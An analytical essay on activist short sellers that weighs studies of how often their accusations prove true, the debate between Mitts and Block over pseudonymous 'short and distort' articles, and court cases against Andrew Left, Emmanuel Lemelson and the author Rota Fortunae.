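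The SEC and the Department of Justice formally investigated only a quarter of the companies, so many of the reports that nobody disproved were never officially tested. The 81% that were not refuted therefore can't all be counted as accurate. A refutation rate of 19% is compatible with a confirmation rate of 34% if about half of all accusations are never settled either way. That share is approximate because the two rates come from samples that differ too much for an exact subtraction.

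Hu and Walther (2020), in *Persistence of Activist Short-Sellers’ Performance*, instead counted the bad things that happened to targets after 316 campaigns by 36 short sellers. The rates they found are far lower than those of Ljungqvist and Qian.

| What happened after the accusation | 113 companies accused in 2006–2011 | 316 campaigns up to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The shares lost their stock exchange listing | 35% | 7.6% |
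| Shareholders brought a class action | 53% | 24.1% |
| The company changed auditors | 38% | 3.5% |
| The company changed its leaders | 80% | 21.5% |

Part of the gap in the first row arises because Hu and Walther counted only delistings for poor performance. The accusations also differed. Only about 14% of the campaigns in the later sample alleged fraud, while Ljungqvist and Qian's short sellers concentrated on questionable accounting and corporate governance, and sometimes hired private investigators or hid cameras outside factories. Just over half of those short sellers' targets were Chinese companies listed in the United States, although excluding them did not change Ljungqvist and Qian's main results. Any single figure for what happens to companies that short sellers accuse therefore mostly reflects the choice of sample.

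Some of these companies would have run into trouble anyway. To allow for this, Appel and Fos compared targets with companies of similar size and valuation in the same industry, over the five years before and after each campaign. The yearly chance that a target forced out its chief executive rose by about 4 percentage points relative to the comparison companies, which averaged 2.6%. The chance of a lawsuit rose by 10 points. Delistings for bankruptcy or liquidation rose by about half a point a year, mainly in the third year after the campaign. Average profitability didn't change detectably.

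Appel and Fos take these results as a sign that the funds were well informed, whether they had picked companies already heading for trouble or had alerted directors and shareholders to it. That seems right for the bankruptcies, since it would be hard to bankrupt a healthy company with a false report. It is less convincing for the lawsuits and the dismissed executives, because a false report could also cause those if enough people believed it.

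Lawsuits are an especially poor check on short sellers' allegations because they often repeat those allegations. The D&O Diary warns that a class action based mainly on a short seller's research may not indicate actual fraud. In 2025, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a shareholder's suit against the quantum computing company IonQ (Fortune, 2025). The suit relied on a short report that used anonymous sources and carried long disclaimers about its own accuracy, and the court held that the shareholder had not shown that the report revealed the truth. A table like the one above would still include IonQ in its class action row.

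A settlement doesn't prove much either. In 2011 Jon Carnes, writing as "Alfred Little", accused the mining company Silvercorp of exaggerating its production. One report sent the shares down 20% in a day and earned him $2.8 million. British Columbia's securities regulator later said he had not given a full and fair picture of the opinions of geologists he had hired, but found that this fell short of fraud. Silvercorp paid $14 million to settle one of the class actions that followed, according to the Bocconi Students Investment Club. A researcher who treated settlements as confirmation would have counted this accusation as true.

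The company's own reaction may be more informative. Brendel and Ryans (2021), in *Responding to Activist Short Sellers*, classified the responses to 351 reports from 1996 to 2018. Companies answered 31% of the reports, usually with a public denial. They sued or threatened to sue the short seller after 6% of the reports, and hired outside lawyers to investigate the accusation after 4%, or about 14 reports. Companies that investigated were later delisted and faced SEC enforcement actions over their accounting significantly more often than other targets. Delaware law, under which most listed US companies are incorporated, requires directors to investigate only when there are clear signs of fraud or crime, so a board that opens an investigation has probably seen something that worries it.

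Most accused companies said nothing. In Brendel and Ryans's sample, the silent companies' share prices did not fall significantly on average when the report came out, and these companies had fewer bad outcomes later than those that responded. Many of them probably kept quiet because hardly anyone had believed the report, so there was no damage to repair. In Gao and Lu's model, by contrast, investors assume the worst when an accused company fails to answer.

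### Why a price fall is weak evidence

Short sellers often point to the share price as proof that they were right. In Ljungqvist and Qian's sample, target companies' shares fell by 8.2% on the day of the first report, 21.9% within three months and 56.8% within a year, after adjusting for market movements. Other samples show smaller falls. In Appel and Fos's data, the average abnormal return was −7% from 20 trading days before the announcement to 20 days after it, and about −10% by day 100, with no recovery. In *Textual Analysis of Short-seller Research Reports* (2021, revised December 2025), Han and Lopez-Lira found a fall of 4.9% on the day of publication and a further 18% over the next 12 months. Hu and Walther found an average fall of only 9% over a full year.

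A fall in the share price that lasts a year is better evidence for an allegation than one that lasts a day, because the effect of a simple lie should fade as the company publishes its results. But the shares may have been overpriced for a reason other than the one the short seller gave. Targets tend to be fast-growing companies with high valuations, and their shares can fall without any fraud. The campaign itself may also harm the company. Appel and Fos found that targets invested less in the years after a campaign, which could mean that they had fewer good projects than investors had thought, or that the accusation had made it harder to raise money.

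Appel and Fos also found that, over the 41 trading days around the announcement, shares fell by an average of 10.8% if the accusation was later confirmed and 6.9% if it was not. A $5 million short position held throughout that period would therefore earn $540,000 before costs from a confirmed accusation and $345,000 from an unconfirmed one. A short seller who covers within weeks thus earns almost two thirds as much when the accusation is never confirmed.

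The gap widened to about 25 percentage points after 200 days, so a short seller who waits earns much more for being right. Appel and Fos advise caution about this number because it comes from sorting campaigns by later events. A bankruptcy, for example, both confirms the accusation and destroys the share price.

Investors also seem to give little extra weight to claims that can be checked. Share prices fell by an average of 8% after campaigns that made specific accusations, against 3% after those that only called the shares overpriced, but the difference could be due to chance. Across all campaigns, Appel and Fos found no strong evidence that verifiable accusations moved prices more than unverifiable ones, even though the verifiable ones proved correct much more often. A short seller whose pay depends on the first price move may earn no more by finding a checkable fact than by making a plausible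 prediction.

Brendel and Ryans are more optimistic and conclude that the initial market response is an effective indicator of a report's merit. The averages give them some support, since companies whose shares barely moved had less trouble later. But shares fell by an average of 6.9% after unconfirmed claims and 10.8% after confirmed ones, and individual results varied widely, so the size of the fall is not much help in judging a single accusation.

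Hu and Walther's main result also counts against judging critics by prices. Price falls in a short seller's past campaigns did not predict price falls in later ones over any period they tried. But short sellers whose earlier targets had more often been delisted were more likely to pick new targets that would be delisted, face a class action or replace their leaders. Investors seem to have noticed, because prices fell further when these short sellers published. In *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas report that heavier shorting before a fraud accusation also predicted more restated accounts, auditor changes, class actions and delistings, as well as a share price about 25% lower a year later.

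Short sellers' own statistics should carry less weight. Grizzly Research, itself an activist short seller, counted 1,100 publications against 906 companies between January 2018 and August 2025. It reports in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Defamation Lawsuits Against Activist Short Sellers* that 24 of the targets sued and that none of their shares made a lasting recovery relative to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. But companies are more likely to respond after a large price fall, so those that sue are probably among the worst hit. A share price that stays low also doesn't show which accusations, if any, were true.

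### From confirmed to true

The share of accusations that are true can be much higher than the confirmation rate, or somewhat lower. Suppose that a share T of all accusations is true, that true accusations are confirmed with probability d, and that researchers mistakenly count a false accusation as confirmed with probability e. The confirmation rate is then

Td + (1 − T)e.

For a rate of 30%, as in Kartapanis's sample, the share of true accusations works out as follows.

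| Chance that a true accusation is confirmed (d) | Share true if e is 0 | Share true if e is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 25% |
| 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 40% | 75% | 67% |

Nobody knows d, but there are reasons to think it is well below 90%. The SEC weighs the likely penalties against the cost of an investigation before it opens one, as Brendel and Ryans note, so it may ignore a real fraud at a small company. When a company's own lawyers investigate, attorney–client privilege lets the company keep their findings secret. Confirmation can also come after a study has ended. In August 2024, the short seller Hindenburg Research wrote that most of the revenue of the software company iLearningEngines appeared to be fake. The company filed for bankruptcy that December, but prosecutors did not indict its chief executive and chief financial officer until April 2026. A study that required criminal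 charges would have missed the case if it ended in 2025, and a study that required convictions would need to run even longer.

The second column of shares matters because researchers can mistake coincidence for confirmation. If a short seller predicts trouble in general terms, the dismissal of a chief executive may look like proof even if it had another cause. This is more likely when a report makes many accusations. According to CUHK Business School, short sellers often make a wide range of allegations in the hope that some will stick, and in Brendel and Ryans's sample 87% of reports criticized the business, 65% criticized the accounting and 54% alleged fraud. If a report makes five accusations and one proves correct, a researcher who counts reports may record a success, while counting each accusation would give one success and four failures.

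The way reports enter a database can also raise the rate. Appel and Fos found their campaigns through press coverage, and the press is more likely to cover a dramatic, well-documented accusation than a weak one. They checked whether the largest funds also posted obscure campaigns on Seeking Alpha, a website for investors' articles, and found little sign of it, but this check did not cover other short sellers. Hu and Walther began with 1,123 campaigns and kept 316. To measure track records, they had to drop short sellers with only one campaign, and Appel and Fos left out pseudonymous authors. Both samples therefore largely exclude the critics with the least reputation to lose.

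## Signs of distortion in prices, names and stakes

Confirming an accusation can take years, and many are never confirmed. Investors and regulators would therefore like to recognize distortion within days of a report, from how the share price moves, whether the author uses a real name, who traded beforehand, and how much the short seller had at risk. Such a sign is useful only if it appears much more often with distorted reports than with honest ones, and most proposed signs do not.

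### A study of pseudonymous attacks

Mitts made the best-known attempt to detect distortion from market data. He collected all 14,730 articles that Seeking Alpha published under the heading "Short Ideas" from 2010 to 2017. He dropped articles that came within a week of another about the same company and articles about companies worth less than $2 billion, which left 4,785. Three hired workers looked up each author's profile. Mitts counted an author as pseudonymous only if all three agreed that the profile did not refer to an identifiable person.

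Pseudonymous and real-name authors tend to choose different companies, so a simple comparison could mislead. Pseudonymous authors wrote about drug and biotech companies more than twice as often as real-name authors did. Mitts therefore matched each pseudonymous article with a real-name article about a similar company, using size, profits, debts, industry, share volatility, and the hour and year of publication. Some real-name articles were matched with several pseudonymous ones. The final sample had 2,900 articles, 1,720 of them pseudonymous.

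Shares fell by about 1% relative to the market after both pseudonymous and real-name articles. After the pseudonymous articles, they were down 1.06% on the second trading day but only 0.73% on the fifth, having recovered about a third of the loss. Mitts found no such reversal after the real-name articles.

The difference is clearer for large falls. Mitts's estimates imply that after a 10% fall around a pseudonymous article, the shares regained about half a percentage point over the next few days. After a 10% fall around a real-name article, they lost a further 1.3 points. Most of the gap therefore came from continued falls after real-name articles, rather than from the rebounds that the phrase "short and distort" would lead readers to expect.

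The difference doesn't help much in judging a single article, either. Mitts also counted how often shares did at least two percentage points better in the days after the initial reaction than during it. This happened after 37% of pseudonymous articles and 33% of real-name ones.

Mitts put the total mispricing at $20.1 billion. He took every share sold on the day of a pseudonymous article or in the four trading days after it, and calculated how much more the sellers would have received at the price on the fifth. They sold about $4.9 trillion worth of shares, so someone who sold $10,000 worth lost about $41 on average. Some of that loss may be unrelated to the articles, since ordinary growth would account for nearly $6 billion of the total if share prices in general were rising by 10% a year. Mitts notes that the money went from sellers to buyers and is not a measure of the harm to society.

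He then checked options data for signs that somebody had profited. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls, while a call option is the right to buy and gains value when the price rises. On the day of a pseudonymous article, the number of outstanding calls fell by about 8% relative to puts, compared with the preceding days and with real-name articles. From the second to the fifth day, it rose by about 9% relative to puts.

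The published count of outstanding options lags by a day, so the first shift reflects trades made the day before publication. At that point, only the author, anyone the author had told, and possibly Seeking Alpha's editors knew an article was coming. Mitts concedes that he can't prove the authors were the buyers.

Liars and honest short sellers both buy puts before they publish, so those purchases don't distinguish them. The later shift toward calls is more suspicious, because someone who tells others that a share is worth less and then bets on its recovery may never have believed the report. But an honest seller might also buy calls after concluding that other investors had overreacted, as they do after a true tip in Van Bommel's model. Mitts accepts that a trader could offer this defense in court.

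### The Insulet example

Mitts illustrates the pattern with Insulet, which makes insulin pumps. On November 29, 2016, a pseudonymous author called SkyTides claimed to have evidence that the company had paid off a whistleblower. The evidence was a court's agreement to seal documents in a former employee's lawsuit, from which SkyTides inferred a settlement. Mitts saw no obvious false statement in the article, which mostly reported other people's allegations. Insulet's shares fell from $35.21 on the day before publication to $32.77 on December 1, and were back at about $35 on December 5. The number of outstanding puts rose sharply on the day before the article and fell afterwards.

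Carson Block, the founder of Muddy Waters, disputes almost all of this in *Distorting the Shorts* (2022). He points out that SkyTides had published a first report on Insulet two weeks earlier, and that the shares rose 5.6% that day. He also lists ten comparable companies whose shares fell by an average of 5.2% between November 28 and December 1, against 6.9% for Insulet, so most of Insulet's fall probably had nothing to do with SkyTides.

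Block's figures explain the fall better than they explain the recovery. From December 1 to December 5 the ten companies gained 2.4% on average, while Insulet gained 7.2%. Tandem, which also makes insulin pumps, had fallen 16% and regained only about 1%.

Block also contacted SkyTides, who sent him part of a tax form showing trades in 14 put contracts on Insulet, for a profit of about $1,370. According to Block, SkyTides made these trades before the first report and had told nobody that a report was coming. If that is true, the puts Mitts noticed belonged to somebody else, who may just have wanted protection in a bad week for medical device companies.

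### Block's objections to the sample

Block's most damaging finding comes from the spreadsheet that Mitts published with his study. Seeking Alpha generally requires authors to state whether they have a position in the shares they write about. Only 359 of the 1,720 pseudonymous articles (21%) disclosed a short position. For another 338, the spreadsheet doesn't show whether the author was short. Even if short sellers had written all 338, they would have written only about two fifths of the articles in total.

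Block separately examined the 359 articles whose writers openly stood to gain from a fall in the share price. He found no meaningful rebound, and the shares fell further than they did after real-name articles. He also saw no unusual buying of puts before publication. These articles therefore did not produce the pattern that Mitts treats as a sign of manipulation.

Many of the other authors hardly attacked anyone. An earlier version of the study names ten pseudonymous authors as examples, and Block looked up nine of them. Midnight Trader was a market news service with 1,559 articles. Bargain Bin described the restaurant chain Chipotle as a wonderful company whose shares cost too much.

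Block then turned to earnings announcements, when prices and options trading are usually volatile. Excluding those by disclosed short sellers, 402 of the articles appeared within ten days of an announcement, and these showed a clear reversal. For the remaining 959, prices moved by only −0.27% around publication, which could be chance. The options data also fit the earnings explanation better than manipulation. Near announcements, the number of outstanding puts kept growing after the article came out, when a manipulator would be expected to sell.

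This seriously weakens Mitts's conclusion but doesn't quite refute it. Mitts compared pseudonymous articles with real-name ones, and real-name authors presumably write around earnings dates too. Earnings can explain the difference between the groups only if pseudonymous authors published closer to the announcements or wrote about a different kind of news. Block doesn't say how many real-name articles appeared near earnings dates. A fairer test would also match the two groups on how close to earnings dates their articles appeared.

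The reversal also depends on the size of the companies. Block found it when he used Mitts's minimum of $2 billion, but not when he lowered the minimum to $1.5 billion, $1 billion or $500 million, or removed it. He suspects that Mitts chose the cut-off to get the result. Mitts says he excluded smaller companies because their share prices react slowly and vary more, which makes reversals hard to detect.

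One of Block's own results counts against his suspicion. The reversal generally became sharper when he raised the minimum company value above $2 billion. If the pattern were due entirely to a lucky cut-off, it should weaken whether he raised or lowered the minimum. Block thinks it sharpens because earnings matter more to investors in large companies. Even if the reversal is real, we could learn little from it about the usual targets of activist short sellers. A commercial database lists 1,329 short campaigns for the same period, and only about 26% concerned companies worth at least $2 billion.

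Block also dismisses the $20.1 billion as 0.02% of the companies' combined market value. That comparison makes the figure look too small, because most of those shares did not change hands. The $20.1 billion is about 0.4% of actual trading, which is still small.

### Who was paying whom

Both men had a financial interest in the dispute. Block makes his living from activist short selling, and in October 2021 he received a search warrant in a Justice Department investigation of short sellers. Mitts first published his study in June 2018 and started a consulting firm two months later. According to The Japan Times (2022), his clients included Farmland Partners, Banc of California, Burford Capital and Neovasc, which were all trying to repel short sellers. An unnamed source told the newspaper that Mitts began consulting for the Justice Department in 2019. Mitts says he stopped working for short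 sellers' targets in April 2020.

Mitts discloses in his study, which also became the basis of a petition for new SEC rules, that he consults on "short-and-distort" matters, and says he has no financial interest in the cases it covers. Block considers this disclosure inadequate and puts Mitts's fee at about $900 an hour. Block also notes that the 2018 version described some authors as "trustworthy", while the 2020 version, based on the same data, calls them "non-liar".

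Their interests conflicted directly over Burford Capital, which finances lawsuits. Muddy Waters published a report against Burford in 2019, and Burford hired Mitts to look for illegal trading around the report. Burford then sued the London Stock Exchange to obtain detailed trading records. The English High Court dismissed the claim in 2020 and found that Mitts's analysis contained no substantial evidence of the manipulation he alleged. The judgment concerned different data, so it doesn't settle whether his study of Seeking Alpha is right.

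Mitts gave a partial reply to Block in an interview at a Berkeley conference in 2022. Institutional Investor's *The DOJ's Short Seller Probe Was the Star of a Debate* reports that he conceded that perhaps only 30% of the authors were short. He said the others might have concealed their positions, tipped off traders or taken money from a short seller. Block asked for the evidence, but Mitts's data can't show whether any of these things happened. The article reports no answer from him about earnings dates or the size cut-off.

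Robert Jackson, a former SEC commissioner, defended Mitts at the conference by pointing to Block's search warrant. The warrant is a good reason to check Block's figures, but it doesn't make them wrong. Anyone can download the spreadsheet and count the disclosed short positions.

### Whether a pseudonym is a warning

A pseudonym lets an author escape a bad reputation, so one sign to look for is an author who disappears after being wrong. In Mitts's matched sample, about 23% of pseudonymous articles were the author's last, compared with 19% of articles published under real names. When a pseudonymous author's earlier articles had preceded large reversals and the latest one hardly moved the price, that article was the author's last about 95% of the time.

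This is weaker evidence that discredited authors switch identities than it first appears, because Mitts reports a similar result for real-name authors in a footnote. Perhaps people stop writing when nobody listens to them.

Mitts looked for authors who had returned under a new name by comparing writing habits such as punctuation and word length. As pseudonymous authors published more articles, their style came to resemble that of authors who had already left the site. He suggests that they disguise their style at first and relax later, but warns that the sample was limited and the result could be chance. He also found that pseudonymous articles did not use fraud-related words more often than real-name ones, so alarming vocabulary would not have identified them either.

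A pseudonym therefore removes one restraint on lying, but these data don't show that most pseudonymous writers lie. Even Mitts found that share prices recovered only part of their fall on average, which he takes to mean that some of the information was true.

### Reversals after fraud accusations

The reversal test can also be applied to accusations that clearly came from activist short sellers. In their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas report that in a third of the fraud campaigns they studied, the target's share price fell and rebounded within five days. Over longer periods, these companies' shares did no better than those of the other targets, although they should have if the rebounds meant that investors had seen through false accusations.

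Ordinary price movements could produce a rate of one third. Suppose share prices fall at first in two thirds of campaigns, and after a fall the next move is as likely to be up as down. A third of all campaigns will then show a fall and a rebound, even if every seller is honest. The exact fraction depends on how large a rebound has to be to count.

*Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (2024) limits its conclusion to activists who accuse companies of fraud under their own names. It therefore doesn't contradict Mitts, whose study covered pseudonymous authors who mostly didn't allege fraud. It does show that a five-day price reversal is a poor test of an accusation from a known short seller.

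A student thesis from Riga, *Activist Short Selling Campaigns* (Ogorodniks and Sîrbu, 2018), reaches a similar conclusion with a stricter definition. It examined 940 campaigns against US-listed companies from 2010 to 2017. In 12% of them (about 113), the shares fell substantially and then returned to their earlier price within about three months. An honest seller's mistake can cause the same pattern, so the thesis did not treat all of these as manipulation. It estimated that between 2.3% and 5.4% of all campaigns were manipulative.

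That range deserves little weight, because it comes from what they call a back-of-the-envelope method and depends on their model of how honest and dishonest sellers behave. But even at its upper end, fewer than half of the reversals would have come from manipulation.

The test is even weaker when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports are manipulative and 40 of those cause a reversal, and that 30% of the 950 honest reports also cause one. Manipulators would then account for only 40 of the 325 reversals, or about one in eight. A regulator who investigated every reversal would spend most of its time on honest sellers, and would still miss the ten manipulators whose lies held up longer than the test allows.

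### What a costly stake reveals

The amount of short selling before publication seems to be more informative than the price movement after it. Ahn and colleagues found a gap of about 25 percentage points between the one-year returns of heavily and lightly shorted targets. The gap remained after they controlled for the accuser's track record, so it seems to reflect the quality of the evidence in each case.

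The proposed explanation is that a short seller who has discovered something publishes only if the expected profit exceeds the cost and risk of the short position. If borrowing the shares costs 40% a year and the seller expects the truth to take six months to come out, the fees will come to 20% of the position's value, so the trade is worthwhile only if the seller expects the price to fall by more than 20%. At a fee of 2% a year, a fall of just over 1% would be enough. Heavy shorting despite a high fee therefore suggests that somebody has serious evidence. Consistent with this explanation, the link between shorting and later losses was stronger when borrowing was expensive and when the risk of a short squeeze was high.

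The borrowing fee hardly deters a short seller who plans to lie and close the position within two days, since borrowing for that long at 40% a year costs about 0.2% of the shares' value. The larger risk is that the report convinces no one. If the price would fall by 7% when investors believe the report and rise by 5% when the company refutes it immediately, the bet is profitable on average only when the chance of being believed is above 5/12, or about 42%. A critic who earns 7 for a confirmed flaw and loses 5 for a rejected one faces the same threshold.

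Suppose investors believe a short seller with good documents 80% of the time and a bluffer 30% of the time. With a $10 million position, the first expects to gain $460,000 and the second to lose $140,000. Doubling the position doubles both amounts, so only the seller with documents wants a larger one. But a more skilful bluffer, whom investors believe half the time, expects to gain $100,000 and would also want a larger position. A large stake is therefore a sign of honesty only to the extent that investors can tell good evidence from bad before the seller covers, and otherwise it increases the reward for lying.

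The evidence on stakes is also limited because short-selling data for US shares normally give only a total for each company, since individual sellers do not have to disclose their positions publicly. Heavy shorting before an activist's report may therefore come partly or entirely from other investors who independently reached the same conclusion, or from clients the activist had tipped off.

The same problem affects the search for short sellers who cover early. Ahn and colleagues found no systematic sign of rapid covering after fraud accusations. But Hu and Walther point out about their own data that new short sellers may arrive while the activist is leaving, which would keep the total unchanged. Some activists probably do cover quickly, since Muddy Waters and others explicitly reserve the right to cover at once.

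### Records of failed targets

A short seller's record of delisted targets is another sign that doesn't depend on the first price movement. Hu and Walther found that this record predicts later delistings. A good record is also worth a lot to the seller. A seller whose record was one standard deviation better than average caused the target's share price to fall about 1.7 percentage points more on the day of publication, in a sample where the average fall was 4%. Short positions also grew more in the week before these sellers published.

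Unsuccessful sellers may drop out and leave only the lucky ones in the data, so Hu and Walther repeated the analysis with sellers who had published at least five campaigns. They got similar results. But only about 24 of the 316 campaigns, which came from 36 sellers, ended in a delisting, so many individual records must rest on a handful of delistings or none. A new critic has no record and needs years to build one.

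Judging accusers by how many of their targets are delisted can also reward them for choosing weak companies rather than for making true accusations. Many weak companies will fail even if every report about them gives the wrong cause. Measuring accuracy would require comparing each allegation with what investigators later found, which is much harder than counting delistings.

Costly stakes and records of failed targets are the only signs here with reasonable support, and both are better evidence that a company is in trouble than that its accuser is telling the truth. A reversal, a pseudonym or a purchase of puts doesn't justify suspicion by itself, because each is too common among honest critics. It would be far more revealing to know that a particular seller had bet on a recovery while still telling the public to expect a fall. Market totals can't show that, because they combine everyone's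 trades. Proving it takes the seller's own account records and messages, which usually only a court or regulator can obtain.

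## What courts punished

Prosecutors had that kind of evidence against Andrew Left, who published under the name Citron Research. On June 1, 2026, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted him on 13 of 17 counts of securities fraud. He made at least $21 million between 2018 and 2023 by trading around his own publications, according to *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California. The law firm Fenwick notes in *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) that the prosecution didn't depend on his reports being false. Some of the companies he accused later came under regulators' scrutiny for fraud.

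Two earlier cases concerned false accusations instead. In *SEC v. Lemelson*, a jury found that three statements from a months-long campaign were false. In *Farmland Partners v. Rota Fortunae*, a pseudonymous author retracted his article before trial.

### What Left published and how he traded

On the morning of November 20, 2018, Left invited a portfolio manager to help him make "some fast money" by assembling a case for buying Nvidia from other analysts' notes. He then bought call options expiring three days later. At 10:17, with Nvidia trading at about $144, he announced that Citron was buying the stock and expected it to reach $165 before $120. Within two hours he had sold everything he held before the announcement, at $150 to $151, for a profit of at least $960,000. The price was back at $144 the next day.

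The Justice Department's *First Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes similar trades in many other companies. The table gives the prosecutors' account of five of them. Stocktwits reports in *The Short Seller Who Took On GameStop Just Got Convicted Of Fraud* that the jury convicted Left over all five and Nvidia.

| Company | What Left published | What he did next | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2018 | Citron is "long" for this quarter | Ordered a sale of options within a minute, and sold about 81% of his position by the next day's close | $6.6 million |
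| Facebook, December 2018 | Target of $160, with the shares at $129 | Sold about 89% within six hours and the rest within two days | At least $680,000 |
| Roku, January 2019 | "Uninvestable" | Closed his whole short position within 82 minutes | At least $700,000 |
| American Airlines, June 2020 | Going back to $10, with the shares at about $20 | Placed orders to cover at $18 to $19.50, and finished within 43 minutes | $340,000 |
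| Palantir, November 2020 | Shorting with a target of $20, with the shares at $31 | Began covering after eight minutes and finished the next trading day | $800,000 |

Left recommended buying Nvidia, Tesla and Facebook, so a person can commit the same offense by praising a stock. Prosecutors said he traded against his own advice. When he covered a short position, for example, he was buying shares he had just encouraged others to sell.

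Prosecutors argued that the scheme worked only if investors thought Left's positions were sincere. A short seller who says a $31 share is worth $20, and stays short until it falls that far, loses money if the analysis is wrong. One who covers at $28 can profit from a brief drop, whether or not the analysis is right. Readers who believed Left was waiting for his target price had a reason to trust him, but that reason disappeared once he covered, in some cases within minutes.

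Some of what he told the public was false. In August 2018 he called the cannabis company Cronos "all hype", raised the possibility of securities fraud, and set a target price of $3.50 when the shares were at $11.50. By the end of the day he had closed more than 60% of his short position. That evening a CNBC host asked whether his short position was as large as it had been that morning, and he answered that he had covered only a "small size". After the Roku trade, he deleted his post and wrote that Citron was watching the company "from the side".

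Prosecutors also accused him of hiding his ties to hedge funds. They said he told funds about reports in advance, took a share of their trading profits, and disguised one fund's payments with invoices for consulting work he never did. They also said he used words such as "fraud" and "smoking gun" partly to attract trading programs that react to news. In a private message about his Facebook report, he said he was really "switching algorithms".

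### How a true statement can be fraudulent

Several of Left's statements about his positions were true when he made them. He owned Tesla shares and options, for example, when he announced that Citron was long. The prosecution therefore relied on the law of half-truths, which are accurate statements that omit something the listener needs to know.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this idea in *United States v. Stewart* (2018). It said that the duty to disclose the rest comes from "the truth half-spoken" (FindLaw text). Prosecutors don't need to show a separate duty, such as the one a financial adviser owes a client, as they would in a case of pure silence. In *USA v. Jesenik* (2025), before the same court, the defendants argued that the jury might have convicted them merely for failing to disclose things, which would have required proof of a trusting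 relationship with investors. The court upheld the jury instructions because prosecutors had tied each omission closely enough to something the defendants said.

By that reasoning, a short seller who says nothing about trading faces less legal risk than one who announces a short position with a $20 target while already having an order to cover at $28. But prosecutors in Left's case also cited *SEC v. Gallagher*, a 2023 decision by a federal court in New York. According to Fenwick, the court held that anyone who publicly recommends shares takes on a duty to tell the whole truth, and that a hidden intention to trade against the recommendation makes it misleading. On that view, a recommendation could mislead even if its author never mentions a position.

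Accounts differ on what Judge Virginia Phillips told the jury. Institutional Investor reports that her instructions described Left as having engaged in half-truths by not saying that he planned to cover. Carson Block of Muddy Waters, who thinks the instruction was wrong, says it told the jury to consider whether Left should have disclosed his intention to close positions when he posted that he was long or short. Block's milder version seems more likely, because the jury had to decide whether Left had misled anyone.

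Block traces the instruction to a Supreme Court decision about Omnicare. Investors claimed that the company's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, left out facts needed to keep its opinions from misleading. Block objects that Citron was not selling its own shares, had filed no such document, and owed no special duty to its followers on social media. The last objection largely fails under *Stewart* and *Gallagher*, since neither requires a special duty. It is harder to say whether a follower could reasonably infer from "Citron is long" that Left would hold the shares for months, or only that he owned them at that moment. In the Tesla case he had added "for this quarter", which makes the first reading much more natural.

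### "May" and "will"

Left said in a disclaimer that he might trade at any time. Edwin Dorsey, a former newsletter publisher who attended much of the trial, told Institutional Investor that the jury asked for more information about the disclaimer. He said prosecutors argued that a seller who knows he will trade has to say "will".

"May" is true of nearly every investor, so it tells readers very little. It can also mislead them by suggesting that the decision is still open. A doctor who has already accepted a drug company's money misleads patients by saying that doctors "may" receive such payments. The argument is strongest where Left had placed his orders in advance. In December 2018, according to the indictment, he entered orders to sell his put options on Twitter about ten minutes before he published a report attacking the company.

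It is weaker where a seller really hasn't decided. Someone may intend to hold a short position for six months, see the price fall 30% in an hour, and take the profit. The trading records would look much like Left's, but the seller's statement about the position would have been honest when made. Private evidence mattered so much because messages and standing orders can distinguish a seller who lied from one who changed plans.

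### Left's defense

Left testified, which was unusual. Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026) reports that he told jurors he had believed every comment he made about a company, and that no law set how long he had to hold a position afterwards. Outside the courtroom, he said it was inconceivable that he could have moved the share prices of such large companies. Prosecutors countered his claim of sincerity with his own messages, including one in which he wrote that trading around his reports was like taking "candy from a baby" once he realized that individual investors owned the shares.

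Before the trial, Left's lawyers argued that forcing a commentator to disclose trading plans was compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. They also argued that Left had taken nobody's property, because every investor who traded received the shares or money they had bargained for. The court rejected both arguments. The second overlooks why people traded at that price, but Left could raise either one again on appeal.

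The jurors also found Left guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge the judge had dismissed just before the trial. They had filled in an outdated form that still listed it as an 18th count. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that the mistake could threaten the verdict. Left's lawyer asked for a mistrial, and Judge Phillips put off her decision. In late August, Left still planned to appeal after his sentencing, which the judge had set for August 31. The main count carries up to 25 years in prison.

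Left's case has a parallel in Texas. In October 2025 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, revived charges against social media traders whom prosecutors accused of recommending shares while secretly selling them. Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Case Maps New Fraud Frontier* (2026) cites two Sullivan & Cromwell lawyers who point to the decision.

### Three statements about Ligand

Emmanuel Lemelson, a Greek Orthodox priest who ran a small hedge fund, bet against the drug company Ligand Pharmaceuticals in 2014. He published reports and gave interviews about the company. The SEC sued him in 2018, alleging that Ligand's shares had fallen by more than a third during the campaign and that he had made about $1.3 million.

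In November 2021 a jury found Lemelson liable for three statements. In a radio interview, he had said that Ligand's investor relations representative basically agreed with him that Promacta, the company's most important drug, was "going away". The representative denied saying this. In his reports, Lemelson had misdescribed the role of the auditors of Viking, a company that did business with Ligand, and had written that only $21,000 of tangible equity protected Ligand's shareholders against $245 million of debt.

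The jury rejected the SEC's broader claim that the campaign as a whole was a fraudulent scheme. It held Lemelson liable only for specific misstatements of fact, not for being one-sided, alarming or wrong in his predictions. The court fined him $160,000 and prohibited further violations for five years, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in January 2023.

The fine was about an eighth of the $1.3 million profit the SEC had alleged. A seller who expects to keep the profit and pay only a fine that size would gain from lying even if punishment were certain. The comparison is a little unfair to the court, since the jury didn't condemn most of the campaign that produced the profit, and more than four years of litigation is also expensive, though honest defendants have to pay for that too.

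### The article about Farmland Partners

On July 11, 2018, an author calling himself Rota Fortunae published an article on Seeking Alpha about Farmland Partners, a company that owns farms and rents them out. He accused it of inflating its income by lending money to related tenants, who returned the money as rent, and warned that it might become insolvent. He had bet against the company's shares, which fell 39% that day.

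The company sued him for defamation within weeks, before it knew his name. He turned out to be Quinton Mathews, a Texas analyst who sold research to hedge funds. They settled in June 2021. Mathews publicly stated that key claims in the article were wrong and agreed to pay the company a multiple of what he had earned on the trade.

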